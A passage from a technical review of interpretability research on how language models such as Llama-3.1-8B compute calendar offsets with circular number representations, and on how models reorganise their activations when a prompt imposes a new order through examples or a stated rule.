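The factor α sets the size of the new circle relative to the old one. "What is four months after March?" has a raw sum of 7, so steering the sum to 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, steering moved the probability to the intended month, day or hour. The probes were not trained on calendar questions, so this is strong evidence that the two kinds of task share directions that affect the answer.

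However, α was 10, which puts the activation ten times as far from the centre as normal. Success also varied widely by prompt, with the steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. If the model computed the sum using only the circles, moving them at their natural size should have been enough.

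In an independent replication, *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026) found that a smaller change works better. Yudin trained new probes on Llama-3.1-8B and made the intended answer the most likely one in 60% of attempts on sums, 55% on weekdays and 65% on months. When Yudin later compared values of α, the best was 5, which is still well above the natural size and raised the results to 65% on weekdays and 79% on months.

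Yudin also removed the probes' twelve directions at layer 18. Accuracy fell only from 69% to 67% on weekdays and from 92% to 86% on sums. The directions are therefore useful for steering but not necessary for the answer, much like the date probe in Gemma 2 2B. Yudin argues that the model keeps several copies of the sum, at layer 18 and later layers.

The evidence for those copies is hard to interpret. In another experiment, removing twelve newly fitted directions from layer 18 alone cut weekday accuracy to about 25%, which conflicts with the earlier 67%. Removing such directions from eight layers at once did slightly less damage, leaving accuracy at 29%. Directions in layers 19 and 20 also need not be separate copies, because the residual stream carries layer 18's output into later layers. The successful steering is stronger evidence of replication than the removals.

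Weekdays fit the scheme least neatly. In the patches described earlier, Monday counted as 5, but steering worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0. Feucht and colleagues call this messy. The two numberings may be the same. If Monday is 5, then Saturday is 10, Sunday is 11, and the next five days run from 12 to 16. The weekday steering used only the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, where 10 to 16 fall on the same points as 0 to 6. This would explain why Saturday appeared to be 0, but not why Monday counts as 5.

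### The 28 neurons

Each neuron in Llama's MLP has three vectors. It compares the activation h with a gate vector g and an up vector u, multiplies the results, and adds that multiple of its down vector d to the residual stream:

output = SiLU(g · h) × (u · h) × d

SiLU is a smooth function that suppresses negative values. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons whose down vectors point largely into the answer subspace found with DAS. They measured the share of each down vector's length that lies in the subspace and chose a cut-off of 0.4 by eye.

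Only 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, passed for plain sums. Sixteen passed for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one neuron for hours, which the researchers ignored.

They tested the set by switching neurons off. The table gives accuracy for offsets of up to one cycle, and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in that MLP | Chance |
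|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Plain sums | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer-18 MLP's contribution in all four tasks. They are only part of the mechanism, since the other layers and all the attention heads stay active in both tests. Accuracy without them is also well above chance, so the model has some other way to reach an answer. With only the 28 left in the MLP, most of the new mistakes on plain sums involved two large numbers, so the cut-off may have missed neurons with long periods.

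The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow pointing near 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, as in the earlier example of 18 + 4. The other groups compute the remainders for their own periods in parallel.

Individual neurons behave similarly across tasks. One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00, seven months after June and seventeen hours after 16:00. Two others distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, the model gives more probability to the answers just above and below the correct one, so the period-2 circle helps it choose between neighbouring answers.

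These neurons may also partly explain how a model could multiply the coordinates of two numbers, as the Clock method requires. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 have one input vector that responds mainly to the starting hour and another that responds mainly to the offset. In one of these neurons, the gate is active when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the up vector responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. Their product is large only when both conditions hold, in which case the sum also leaves a remainder of 1. Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that the model uses multiplication this way. In plain sums, both input vectors of every neuron respond to both numbers, so the tasks share neurons but don't feed them in exactly the same way.

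### The same question in other words

Feucht and colleagues also reworded the calendar questions, which directly tests whether the mechanism depends on the prompt. When the prompt began "Today is" and asked what day it would be in some number of days, removing the 28 neurons cut accuracy from 95% to 50%. When it asked for the day of a deadline, accuracy fell from 41% to 22%. When it asked what month a woman would give birth, accuracy fell from 19% to 13%, but the model was already close to chance before the removal.

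The neurons therefore matter across different wordings, although the model's ability to use them varies a lot. They weren't enough when the prompt asked for the time of a flight. Normal accuracy for that wording was 39%, and it fell to 23% without the 28 neurons and to 20% with only those neurons left in the MLP. The rest of the layer seems to matter at least as much there, perhaps because it helps the model interpret the question.

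### Where the circles fit in

These findings are consistent with the weekday circle. Feucht and colleagues used the same kind of circular probe as Engels and colleagues, and found the circle for the starting day or month at its own token throughout the network. At the last token, they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had computed the sum.

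| Where | What the model represents for "six months after August" |
|---|---|
| At "August", throughout the network | August's position on the month circle |
| At the last token, around layer 18 | The number 14, on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 |
| At the last token, from about layers 22 to 25 | February's position on the month circle |

This order explains why the earlier interventions on the weekday circle succeeded. Writing Thursday's position into an early layer changed the input day that the model later copied to the last token and used in the addition. Steering along the curve of answers at layer 28 changed the output after the model had converted the sum back into a day. Both interventions could therefore work even if the model doesn't use either circle to add.

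The failure to find a circle at layer 18 is weaker evidence than the patches. The circular probes covered only the five directions in which activations varied most, so a circle of months could have been in other directions. The different sums for the same month don't depend on that search, and they show that the model has a numerical sum at layer 18, but it may also make some use of a month circle there.

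How models convert August to 8 is less certain. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found earlier signs that a model's representation of a word such as "February" includes a number. They trained a probe to read the last digit of numerals from the output of the first MLP in Pythia 1.4B. For 94 of 102 other items, including months, days and letters, the probe also gave the last digit of the item's place in its sequence. They also combined the numerical part of "III" with the remaining part of "Monday" to get "Wednesday".

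If Llama's months carry numbers in the same way, Llama could represent August as both a point on a circle and the number 8 from the first layers onwards. But the experiments that wrote a new day into the circle averaged out everything outside the circle's plane, and the models still counted from the new day. Either that plane overlaps with the directions for the number, or later layers can work out the number from the position on the circle. Removing the numerical part of "August" while leaving its position on the circle unchanged would help decide between these explanations.

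### Other models

The full account applies only to Llama-3.1-8B. Yudin has preliminary results from Qwen-2.5-7B, where the probes worked well only for periods 2 and 100. Juan and colleagues steered plain sums along Fourier features and got the intended answer 52% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B but only about 5% of the time, near chance, in Gemma 4 12B. Gemma might still use one mechanism for sums and calendars, but it probably wouldn't rely on these circles in the same way.

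There is more evidence that models reuse arithmetic in general. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes addition circuitry in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that works in very different contexts. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three other Llama 3 models and found neurons that matter for arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems alike. When a model got a calculation right in one format and wrong in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction. However, both runs used the same numbers, so the copied activations may have carried the finished answer. That would show that the formats share a way of representing results, but not necessarily a way of calculating them.

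### Counting backwards

Feucht and colleagues tested only forward offsets, not questions such as what month comes four months before July or how many months separate July from September.

Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the item one or two places before or after a given one in sequences such as weekdays, months, musical notes and letters. For each of seven sequences, they searched one layer for a small set of MLP neurons that could support the correct answers. For a typical pair of sequences, only 12% of the neurons in either set were in both.

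They then switched off one sequence's neurons while the model worked on another sequence, and replaced the missing activations with ones from the first sequence. Activations from a step of the same size and direction repaired 0.65 more of the damage than activations from a different step, on a scale where 1 means full repair. The model can therefore use one sequence's activations in another, even though the sequences share few neurons.

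This looks quite different from Llama, where almost all the calendar neurons belong to the set for addition. Part of the difference may come from the method, because several small sets of neurons could support the same task, and Desai and Pendharkar don't report how much the sets found by repeated searches for one sequence overlap. Their prompts also state the order of the sequence and include worked examples. The repair result may have a simpler explanation too, because they matched the starting positions, so activations from the same step usually also came from a run whose answer was closer to the right position. They had too few results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make a comparison.

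Patching a backward question, such as "What month is nine months before July?", into a plain sum would show whether Llama-3.1-8B subtracts the same way it adds. The answer is October, and the raw result is 7 − 9 = −2. If the model converts the result to a month first, the patch should give 10, October's number. If it keeps the raw result on the six circles, the patch might give 98, because −2 and 98 fall on the same point on every circle.

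## Teaching a new order through examples in the prompt

Every prompt in the last three sections relied on an order that the model had learned in training. A prompt can also contradict that order, for instance by repeatedly pairing Monday with Thursday and Thursday with Sunday. Language models can pick up such patterns without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations change to match the new pattern.

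### Words on a grid and on a ring

They started with words that have no natural order. For the first task, they placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "sand" and "opera", at random on a four-by-four grid and linked each word to those directly beside, above or below it. A random walk through the grid gave prompts such as "apple bird milk sand sun plane opera", with no mention of a grid. The model should continue with a word linked to the last one. For the second task, they placed ten fruits and vegetables on a ring, and the prompts listed random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk.

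Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. If the last word has two neighbours and the model gives them 40% and 30%, the accuracy is 70%. To follow each word's activations, they averaged them over the latest 50 tokens and applied PCA to the averages.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the 16 averages at layer 26 gradually formed a grid as the prompt grew from 200 to 1,400 tokens. The grid was wider in the middle, which Park and colleagues attribute to the random walk visiting the central words more often. The layout also depended on the layer. In the ring task, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as expected for two fruits, but almost opposite by layer 26, as the ring required. Longer prompts made this clearer. Two smaller or differently tuned Llama models and two Gemma 2 models gave similar results.

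The readout position matters here too. Unlike the weekday in a calendar question, each word in a random walk is also where the model has to predict the next word in the walk, so its late-layer activation should contain information about its neighbours. The prediction task may therefore organise the late layers even if the model hasn't changed what "apple" means.

### How much copying explains

A model could do this task by copying. If "apple bird" appeared earlier in the prompt, "bird" is a valid continuation the next time "apple" appears. Park and colleagues compared Llama's accuracy with that of a perfect copier that needs to have seen the current word once. If each of l examples is equally likely to be any of n words, the chance that a given word has already appeared is

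p = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ

For a ring of 50 words, this gives 64% after 50 examples and 87% after 100. A copier that needs each word to appear twice would reach about 60% after 100. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then much faster, matching neither curve. On hexagonal grids, it was generally below both curves.

That rules out two simple copiers, but a less reliable copying mechanism could improve more slowly. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026, ICLR Blogposts) tested one such mechanism, the induction circuit, which is already known to exist in language models. It has two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding token to each token. Induction heads find earlier appearances of the current token and retrieve what followed them.

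Arditi switched off the heads that fitted each description best, out of 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, and measured accuracy on the four-by-four grid.

| Heads switched off | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 32 random heads | 85% |
| Top 4 induction heads | 60% |
| Top 32 induction heads | 40% |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | Just below 60% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 30% |

This is strong evidence that the model relies heavily on copying. With the 32 induction heads switched off, the grid was still visible in the PCA plot but accuracy had fallen by more than half, so the layout alone isn't enough for good predictions. Switching off the 32 previous-token heads broke up the grid as well as lowering accuracy.

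### Dirichlet energy

A PCA plot can look more or less like a grid, so Park and colleagues also used a numerical measure. The Dirichlet energy of a layout is

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when linked words are close together. The sum runs over every ordered pair, so each link counts twice.

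For example, four words can form a ring, with links from "apple" to "car", "car" to "bird", "bird" to "water", and "water" back to "apple". The first layout below puts them around a square in that order. The second swaps "car" and "bird".

| Word or link | First layout | Second layout |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Car | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Bird | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Water | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
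| Squared distance, apple to car | 2 | 4 |
| Squared distance, car to bird | 2 | 2 |
| Squared distance, bird to water | 2 | 4 |
| Squared distance, water to apple | 2 | 2 |
| Energy (twice the sum) | 16 | 24 |

The layout that follows the ring has less energy. But halving every coordinate of the second layout would reduce its energy to 6 without correcting the order, and putting all four words on the same point would reduce it to zero. A fall in energy is therefore informative about the order only if the layout hasn't simply shrunk.

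In Llama-3.1-8B, the energy fell as the prompt grew and reached its minimum, which was above zero, shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. To rule out shrinking activations as the cause, Park and colleagues standardised the activations and repeated the measurement. They found a similar but noisier pattern.

### Why a ring of words becomes a circle

Energy adds up across dimensions, so we can consider one coordinate at a time. Let x be a vector with one number for each word, and fix its length at 1 so that it can't shrink to zero. The lowest-energy vector gives every word the same number. It has zero energy and contains no information about the ring, and PCA removes it by subtracting the mean.

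For a ring of n words, the next-best lists are the cosine and sine of 2πk/n, where k is the word's place in the ring. They change as little as possible from each word to the next while still having a mean of zero. A wave that goes round m times has energy

4(1 − cos(2πm/n))

For ten words, the energy is 0.76 for a wave that goes round once, 2.76 for one that goes round twice, and 8 for one that alternates between neighbours. A layout that must spread out in two dimensions therefore has the least energy when its coordinates are the cosine and sine waves that go round once, which puts the words on a circle.

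Park and colleagues proved a general version. They required the layout to extend by at least a certain amount in each of several directions, with a different amount for each. A minimum-energy layout then uses the smoothest patterns, and the smoother a pattern is, the larger it is in the layout, so the smoothest appear as the first principal components. Because the required amounts differ, the theorem strictly gives a slightly stretched circle. In Llama, the cosine similarities between the first two components and the predicted patterns were 0.94 and 0.93 for the ring, 0.95 for both on the square grid, and only about 0.75 on the hexagonal grid.

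The theorem describes the lowest-energy layout but not how a model might reach it. Park and colleagues hypothesise that the model runs an implicit optimisation, adjusting the layout to reduce its energy. A much simpler process can have the same effect.

Arditi gave each of the 16 words a random vector, then added to each one the average of its neighbours' original vectors. PCA showed no structure before this step and a clear grid after it. On a ring of n words, the same step multiplies a wave that goes round m times by 1 + cos(2πm/n). For ten words, the factors for m = 1 to 5 are 1.81, 1.31, 0.69, 0.19 and 0. Random vectors contain roughly equal amounts of each wave, so the wave that goes round once becomes the largest and PCA shows a circle. The step lowers the energy relative to the layout's size without any search for a better layout.

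Previous-token heads could do this averaging, because the preceding word in a random walk is always a neighbour. The activations fit this account. When "math" followed "plane", its activations tended to lie between the averages for "plane" and "math". However, real attention heads transform the information they copy. They also work from the start of the prompt, while the grid becomes clear only later. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025), in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*, offer a fuller theory in which activations converge both along the prompt and from layer to layer. They prove that this convergence favours smooth layouts, and use it to explain why the energy falls without reaching zero.

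Energy and visible structure don't always change together. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) found that a ring of 16 words became much clearer in a plot of Llama-3.1-8B's activations between 200 and 1,400 tokens, while a normalised version of the energy rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828. This is probably because the energy includes every direction in the activations, while the plot shows only two.

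### Whether the layout affects the answer

If averaging produces the layout, the layout could be a by-product that the model never uses. Park and colleagues tested this by changing the last word's position in the top two principal components to match another word's. On the ring, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 61% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. Changing three components raised this to 77%. On the grid, the rate was 17% without the change, 57% with two components changed and 68% with three. The top components therefore affect the prediction but don't fully determine it.

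*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026), a replication on a personal blog, removed three directions that contained most of the grid layout. Accuracy fell from 89% to 70%, while removing three random directions had no effect. With the top 32 previous-token heads switched off, removing the grid directions lowered accuracy from 28% to 20%, close to chance.

These results make it unlikely that the layout is purely a by-product, but they don't show that the model uses it as a map. The same directions may carry the identities of neighbouring words, which a copying circuit would need. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, discussed later, tests whether models can use such a layout for anything else.

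Ransome also found that the subspace depended on where each word was in the grid. Different walks produced similar subspaces when the words stayed in the same places, but the subspaces barely overlapped when the same words were rearranged. We would expect this from averaging, since rearranging the words gives each one different neighbours. It also means that the model doesn't use the same plane for every grid.

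### A shuffled week

Weekdays are a harder case because they already have an order. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days around a ring in shuffled order and prompted Llama-3.1-8B with random pairs of neighbours. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the days in a circle in calendar order. Lines joining neighbours from the shuffled ring crossed this circle and formed a star. In the third and fourth components, the same lines formed a ring.

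The model still learned to follow the new order. Its first predictions followed the calendar, but the probability it gave to calendar neighbours fell quickly as the examples contradicted them. Over several hundred examples, the rest slowly disappeared and the model began to predict neighbours from the shuffled week.

The imposed order coexists with the pretrained one. *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, an earlier workshop paper by the same group, says the imposed structure occupies "dimensions other than the one used by the prior". The pretrained order can remain in the two largest components while the imposed order determines the answer, because larger components don't necessarily affect the output more. David and Fomin found that the imposed order can become dominant, at least at some positions, when a prompt states it as a rule.

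It is less clear how much of the ordinary weekday circle survives. Park and colleagues fitted PCA to the activations from the shuffled prompts, so their result shows only that the days have the same arrangement. They didn't test whether the circle lies in the same plane as in ordinary text, or whether each day keeps its angle. They also intervened on principal components only with unrelated words. Nobody has moved a weekday around the imposed ring to see whether the model's prediction changes to match.

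### A ring that may already have been there

The ring in the third and fourth components may have another explanation. The following check is this report's own arithmetic, not a published result.

Once PCA has subtracted their mean, seven averages can vary in only six directions. If the relationship between two days depends only on the number of steps between them, those six directions form three circles, one for each of the first three harmonics of the week. Day k is at angle 2πk/7 on the first circle, 2π·2k/7 on the second and 2π·3k/7 on the third. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that higher harmonics have smaller circles, so the second harmonic should occupy the third and fourth components.

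| Harmonic | Turn from each day to the next | Order around the circle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 51° | Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday, Sunday |
| Second | 103° | Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday |
| Third | 154° | Monday, Wednesday, Friday, Sunday, Tuesday, Thursday, Saturday |

On the second harmonic, three days ahead is a turn of 309 degrees, or 51 degrees backwards, so days three apart in the calendar are next to each other. If the imposed week takes every third day, then even before the model is given any examples, the links between its consecutive days would cross the calendar circle as a star and form a ring in the third and fourth components, as Park and colleagues describe.

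It's unclear from their written description whether they used this order. They say they permuted the days at random and that the new links join days that aren't calendar neighbours. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days on a ring, ignoring rotations and reversals, and 23 of them never join calendar neighbours. Only one of the 23 takes every third day, so an irregular shuffle is more likely if the choice was random.

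Some irregular shuffles would still get part of their ring from the pretrained week. For example, in the order Monday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday, Sunday, Thursday, five of the seven links join days that are three days apart in the normal week. Those would be short on the second harmonic, and the other two would cross the circle.

Park and colleagues don't report a run without examples, which would show how much of the ring was there from the start. The closest evidence is their plot of the energy in each pair of components, where the energy in the third and fourth falls as the prompt gets longer. This suggests that the examples do alter the layout, because an inherited circle wouldn't change by itself. But the plot covers only context lengths from about 6 to 30, and shrinkage could also reduce the energy. A simple baseline could be a list of weekdays in random order, with no consistent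 neighbours, plotted with the same imposed links.

It is unclear whether the examples created the ring, enlarged one that already existed, or taught the model to use it. In each case, the model's behaviour changes: it starts by following the calendar and later follows the shuffled week. A ring that was already in the right order wouldn't alone explain that change.

### Two new layouts at once

Kowalyshyn and colleagues provide evidence that two orders can coexist when neither was learned in pretraining. They arranged the same 16 unrelated words on a grid and on a ring, then built prompts for Llama-3.1-8B from 100-token segments, each taken from a walk on either the grid or the ring. When a 1,400-token prompt mixed the two equally, both the grid and the ring were visible, in different principal components.

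Kowalyshyn and colleagues recover both layouts and emphasise that they lie in orthogonal, or perpendicular, subspaces. Recovering both is informative, but their being perpendicular isn't, because principal components always are. The researchers argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two layouts. That isn't certain, because averaging each word with its neighbours from both graphs would add both patterns to its activation, and PCA might then separate them.

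They also replaced the activation at the last token of a ring prompt with one from a grid prompt that ended in the same word. In late layers, this almost completely shifted the model's preference from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. The replacement even raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never followed that word in the ring prompt. But those neighbours had almost certainly followed it in the grid prompt, so the new activation may have carried over an answer that the model had copied from earlier in that prompt.

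Kowalyshyn and colleagues took the average difference between grid and ring activations and added this single direction at five times its normal size. This recovered about 45% of the change in preference, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. They conclude that the model probably combines copying with some representation of the whole graph.

### Whether the type of task matters

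A random walk asks for another step of the same kind at every word. Many prompts with examples are different, such as a list of countries and capitals followed by a new country. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, compared such tasks in Gemma-2-27B. They measured how straight a path the activations follow from one token to the next. If xₖ is the activation at token k and vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ is the step to the next one, the turn between two steps is

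cₖ = arccos(vₖ · vₖ₊₁ / (‖vₖ‖ ‖vₖ₊₁‖))

They defined straightening as how much the average turn fell from the first layer to a later one. In random walks on a six-by-six grid, straightening in the middle layers increased with the length of the prompt. Across five prompt lengths, average straightening had a correlation of 0.99 with the scores the model gave to valid next words.

To test for copying, Hosseini and colleagues put the exact test sequence earlier in some prompts. This barely changed the results. But the grid has only 120 possible steps, counting both directions, so a prompt of 1,024 words already contains each about eight times on average. A model that copies single steps would gain little from one more repetition.

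A second experiment is more convincing. Each position on a hidden four-by-four grid had four related words, and the prompt showed one of them at random on each visit. Hosseini and colleagues left out the steps between certain pairs of words, although other words from the same two positions did follow each other. The model still favoured the missing steps, though less strongly than those it had seen, and its activations followed a straighter path than in short prompts. Exact copying can't explain this, but a looser kind of copying that treats related words as interchangeable might.

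In the country-and-capital task, more examples increased straightening only in the fixed formatting between the question and the answer, while straightening in the answer didn't change. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that models use different strategies for different kinds of prompt. They tested only Gemma 2 models and didn't intervene on the activations. Their measure follows a path through the prompt, so it can't detect a change in how a set of concepts is arranged if the path stays equally bent.

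Other measures do detect reorganisation in question-and-answer prompts. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, gave eight instruction-tuned models sentences that each had one of two labels. The researchers chose a direction in the models' activations and labelled each sentence by which side of zero its activation fell on along that direction. The model then had to predict the label of a new sentence from the examples.

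When the direction was the first, second, fourth or eighth principal component of the sentences' activations, accuracy rose as the prompt grew, and the two groups became easier to separate in the final layer. For the 32nd, 128th and 512th components, accuracy was much lower and the groups changed little, even after hundreds of examples. Across all conditions, accuracy correlated at 0.83 with how easily a straight boundary could separate the groups.

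The models behaved most like a simple learner that compares each new sentence with the average of each group. Better learning methods could get higher accuracy from the same activations, so some of the failures come from how the models learn rather than from missing information. The tasks used only two labels and straight boundaries, so it is unclear whether the same is true of a ring.

If it is, a shuffled week should be easier to learn when its order matches a strong pattern in the pretrained week, such as the second harmonic. Park and colleagues don't compare different shuffles, so their success with one may be little evidence of how readily Llama would learn the others.

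## Redefining an order by a stated rule

A prompt can also set a new order by stating it, without giving any examples. David and Fomin, researchers at the company Zenity, did this in *Context Is King*. Their prompts introduced a redefined calendar, listed the seven days in a scrambled order, and added that "the normal order does NOT apply." Another line repeated the order with arrows between the days, so that the last day led back to the first. The prompt then asked a question such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?"

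They report that in large models the scrambled order almost completely replaces the calendar order by the end of the prompt, and that the models use the new layout to answer. There is strong evidence that the layout changes but much weaker evidence that the models use it, because a model can answer a one-step question by finding the day in the list and reading the next one.

### Representational similarity analysis

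David and Fomin measured the layouts with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which neuroscientists use to compare patterns of brain activity. RSA starts from a table with a row and a column for each item, and each entry is the distance between two items' patterns. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the basic table as symmetric, with zeros on its diagonal. According to *Representational geometry*, the method's main convenience is that researchers can compare the tables from two brains, or from a brain and a computer model, without first working out which neuron in one corresponds to which unit in the other.

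For the weekdays, David and Fomin asked 36 questions about each day, using six wordings and from one to six steps. They averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt, in a layer three quarters of the way through the network, to get a centroid for each day. The distance between days i and j is

D_ij = 1 − cos(c_i, c_j)

where c_i is the centroid for day i minus the mean of all seven. The subtraction matters because the centroids point in nearly the same direction. Without it, the average cosine was 0.986 for neighbours in the new order and 0.979 for neighbours in the calendar.

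They compared these distances with the number of steps between two items around a ring of N items:

T_ij = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

Here i and j are the items' places in the order. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of numbers, which depends only on how each set ranks the pairs. A score of 1 means the rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

Suppose, for example, that a prompt puts the seasons in the order spring, autumn, summer, winter, and their four centroids form a square in that order. Neighbouring seasons are then 90 degrees apart, at a distance of 1, and opposite seasons are at a distance of 2.

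| Pair | Distance between centroids | Steps in the new order | Steps in the normal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Spring and autumn | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring and winter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summer and autumn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summer and winter | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Autumn and winter | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The score is 1 for the new order and −0.5 for the normal one. With seven days, the score for the normal calendar order depends on how the days are scrambled. If the days always formed a perfect ring in the new order, the score for the calendar order would average exactly zero over all possible scrambles.

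### Scores for the new order and the calendar

The table gives the average scores over ten scrambled orders for models from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Days, new order | Months, new order | Days, calendar | Months, calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
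| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |

For clock hours, Gemma-31B scored 0.82 for the new order and −0.05 for the normal one. When no rule was given, days, months and hours scored roughly 0.6 to 0.8 for their normal order. When the prompt stated the normal week, Gemma-31B's layout matched the calendar (0.87) and not the scrambled order (−0.10), which shows that the activations change with the stated rule.

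Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind most of the calendar evidence, barely shows the effect, scoring only 0.08 for the new order. Qwen-9B adopted a new order for the months but kept the old one for the days. On days, scores for the new order rose with size in the Gemma models, but Qwen-9B scored lower than Qwen-4B. On months, the three smaller Gemma models scored about the same. These results only partly support David and Fomin's claim that scores rise with size within each family.

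The layout followed the new order even when the prompt didn't include a question about it. When the prompt stated the rule and then only mentioned a day, the new order outscored the calendar order by 0.52 in Gemma-31B and 0.41 in Qwen-27B. With a short story, the gaps were 0.46 and 0.41. Both Gemma-31B gaps are well below its gap of 0.90 with questions, so asking about the order probably strengthens the layout.

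The old calendar ring could still exist on a smaller scale when the calendar score is near zero, because RSA shows which layout is larger. A calendar ring in a plane perpendicular to the new one, with 30% of its radius, would raise the calendar score by only about 0.09, which an average over ten scrambles could easily miss. In the shuffled week of Park and colleagues, the new ring similarly existed on a smaller scale than the old one.

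### The day token keeps the calendar

Gemma-31B's centroids still followed calendar order at the weekday in the question, but they followed the scrambled order by the end of the sentence.

The rule comes before the question, so attention could have brought the new order to the weekday token, but the model mostly kept the calendar layout there. Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary preceding text shifted the weekday circle in Llama-3.1-8B without rotating it. The result here is consistent with theirs and extends it to text that contradicts the calendar.

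The model may not need the new order at that point, because the calendar layout already distinguishes the seven days. The scrambled order matters only when the model computes which day comes next.

### Rings, lines and trees

David and Fomin also imposed cycles on common nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair", which have no order of their own. The nouns formed a ring too, so the new layout doesn't need an existing one to rearrange. This was unclear from the shuffled week, where part of the ring might have come from the pretrained order.

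Whether the ring closed depended on the rule stated in the prompt. David and Fomin measured closure by dividing the distance between the last and first items by the typical distance between neighbours. The ratio is about 1 for a closed ring and higher for an open one. For nouns in a numbered list, it fell from 2.7 to 1.06 in Gemma-31B when they added to the prompt that the last item leads back to the first.

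In Gemma-31B, simply naming the first and last weekdays together did not close the ring. The ratio was 2.19, compared with 2.09 for the plain list. Stating the link by position number, without naming the two days together, lowered the ratio to 1.47, and naming them in the statement lowered it to 1.09. Gemma-31B therefore responds to the stated relation and not just to words that appear side by side. In Qwen-27B, stating the link by position made little difference (1.85, compared with 1.96 for the plain list), and even naming the days in the statement lowered the ratio only to 1.36.

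They then gave the seven weekdays different shapes. For a tree, the prompt made one day the parent of two others, each of which had two children. The table shows the RSA scores and the effective dimension, which is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. The result is 1 if the points lie on a line and 2 if they form an evenly spaced flat ring. Seven points can reach at most 6.

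| Order in the prompt | What the score compares | Gemma-31B: score, dimension | Qwen-27B: score, dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (read at the weekday) | Steps around the calendar | 0.59, 4.8 | 0.77, 5.0 |
| Cycle | Steps around the new ring | 0.72, 4.0 | 0.71, 3.8 |
| Line | Steps around the new ring | 0.39, 1.5 | 0.65, 2.7 |
| Tree | Difference in level | 0.67, 1.8 | 0.68, 2.1 |

In both models, the same seven words therefore take on a clearly different layout when the prompt describes a tree, one that no reordering of the calendar ring could produce. But a high score against a ring is weak evidence of a closed ring, because Qwen-27B scored nearly as well against the ring when the prompt described an open line. Seven evenly spaced points on a straight line would score 0.62 if the method used ordinary distances. The imposed cycles also spread over about four dimensions, so they are far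 from flat circles.

The other layout can only loosely be called a tree. The score measures whether days on the same level are close together, so it wouldn't change if two children swapped parents. In a larger tree of nouns, parents and children were the farthest apart. David and Fomin acknowledge that they haven't shown a faithful tree.

With seven days, the model could get the same grouping from each day's role in the statements, because the top day appears only as a parent, the bottom four only as children, and the middle two as both. But roles can't fully explain the grouping. In a tree of 31 nouns, the three middle levels all have both roles, and the level score was still 0.73 in Gemma-31B and 0.63 in Qwen-27B. Stating each link on its own line and shuffling the lines barely changed the level scores, so they don't depend on siblings appearing together in the list.

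### Swapping one day for another

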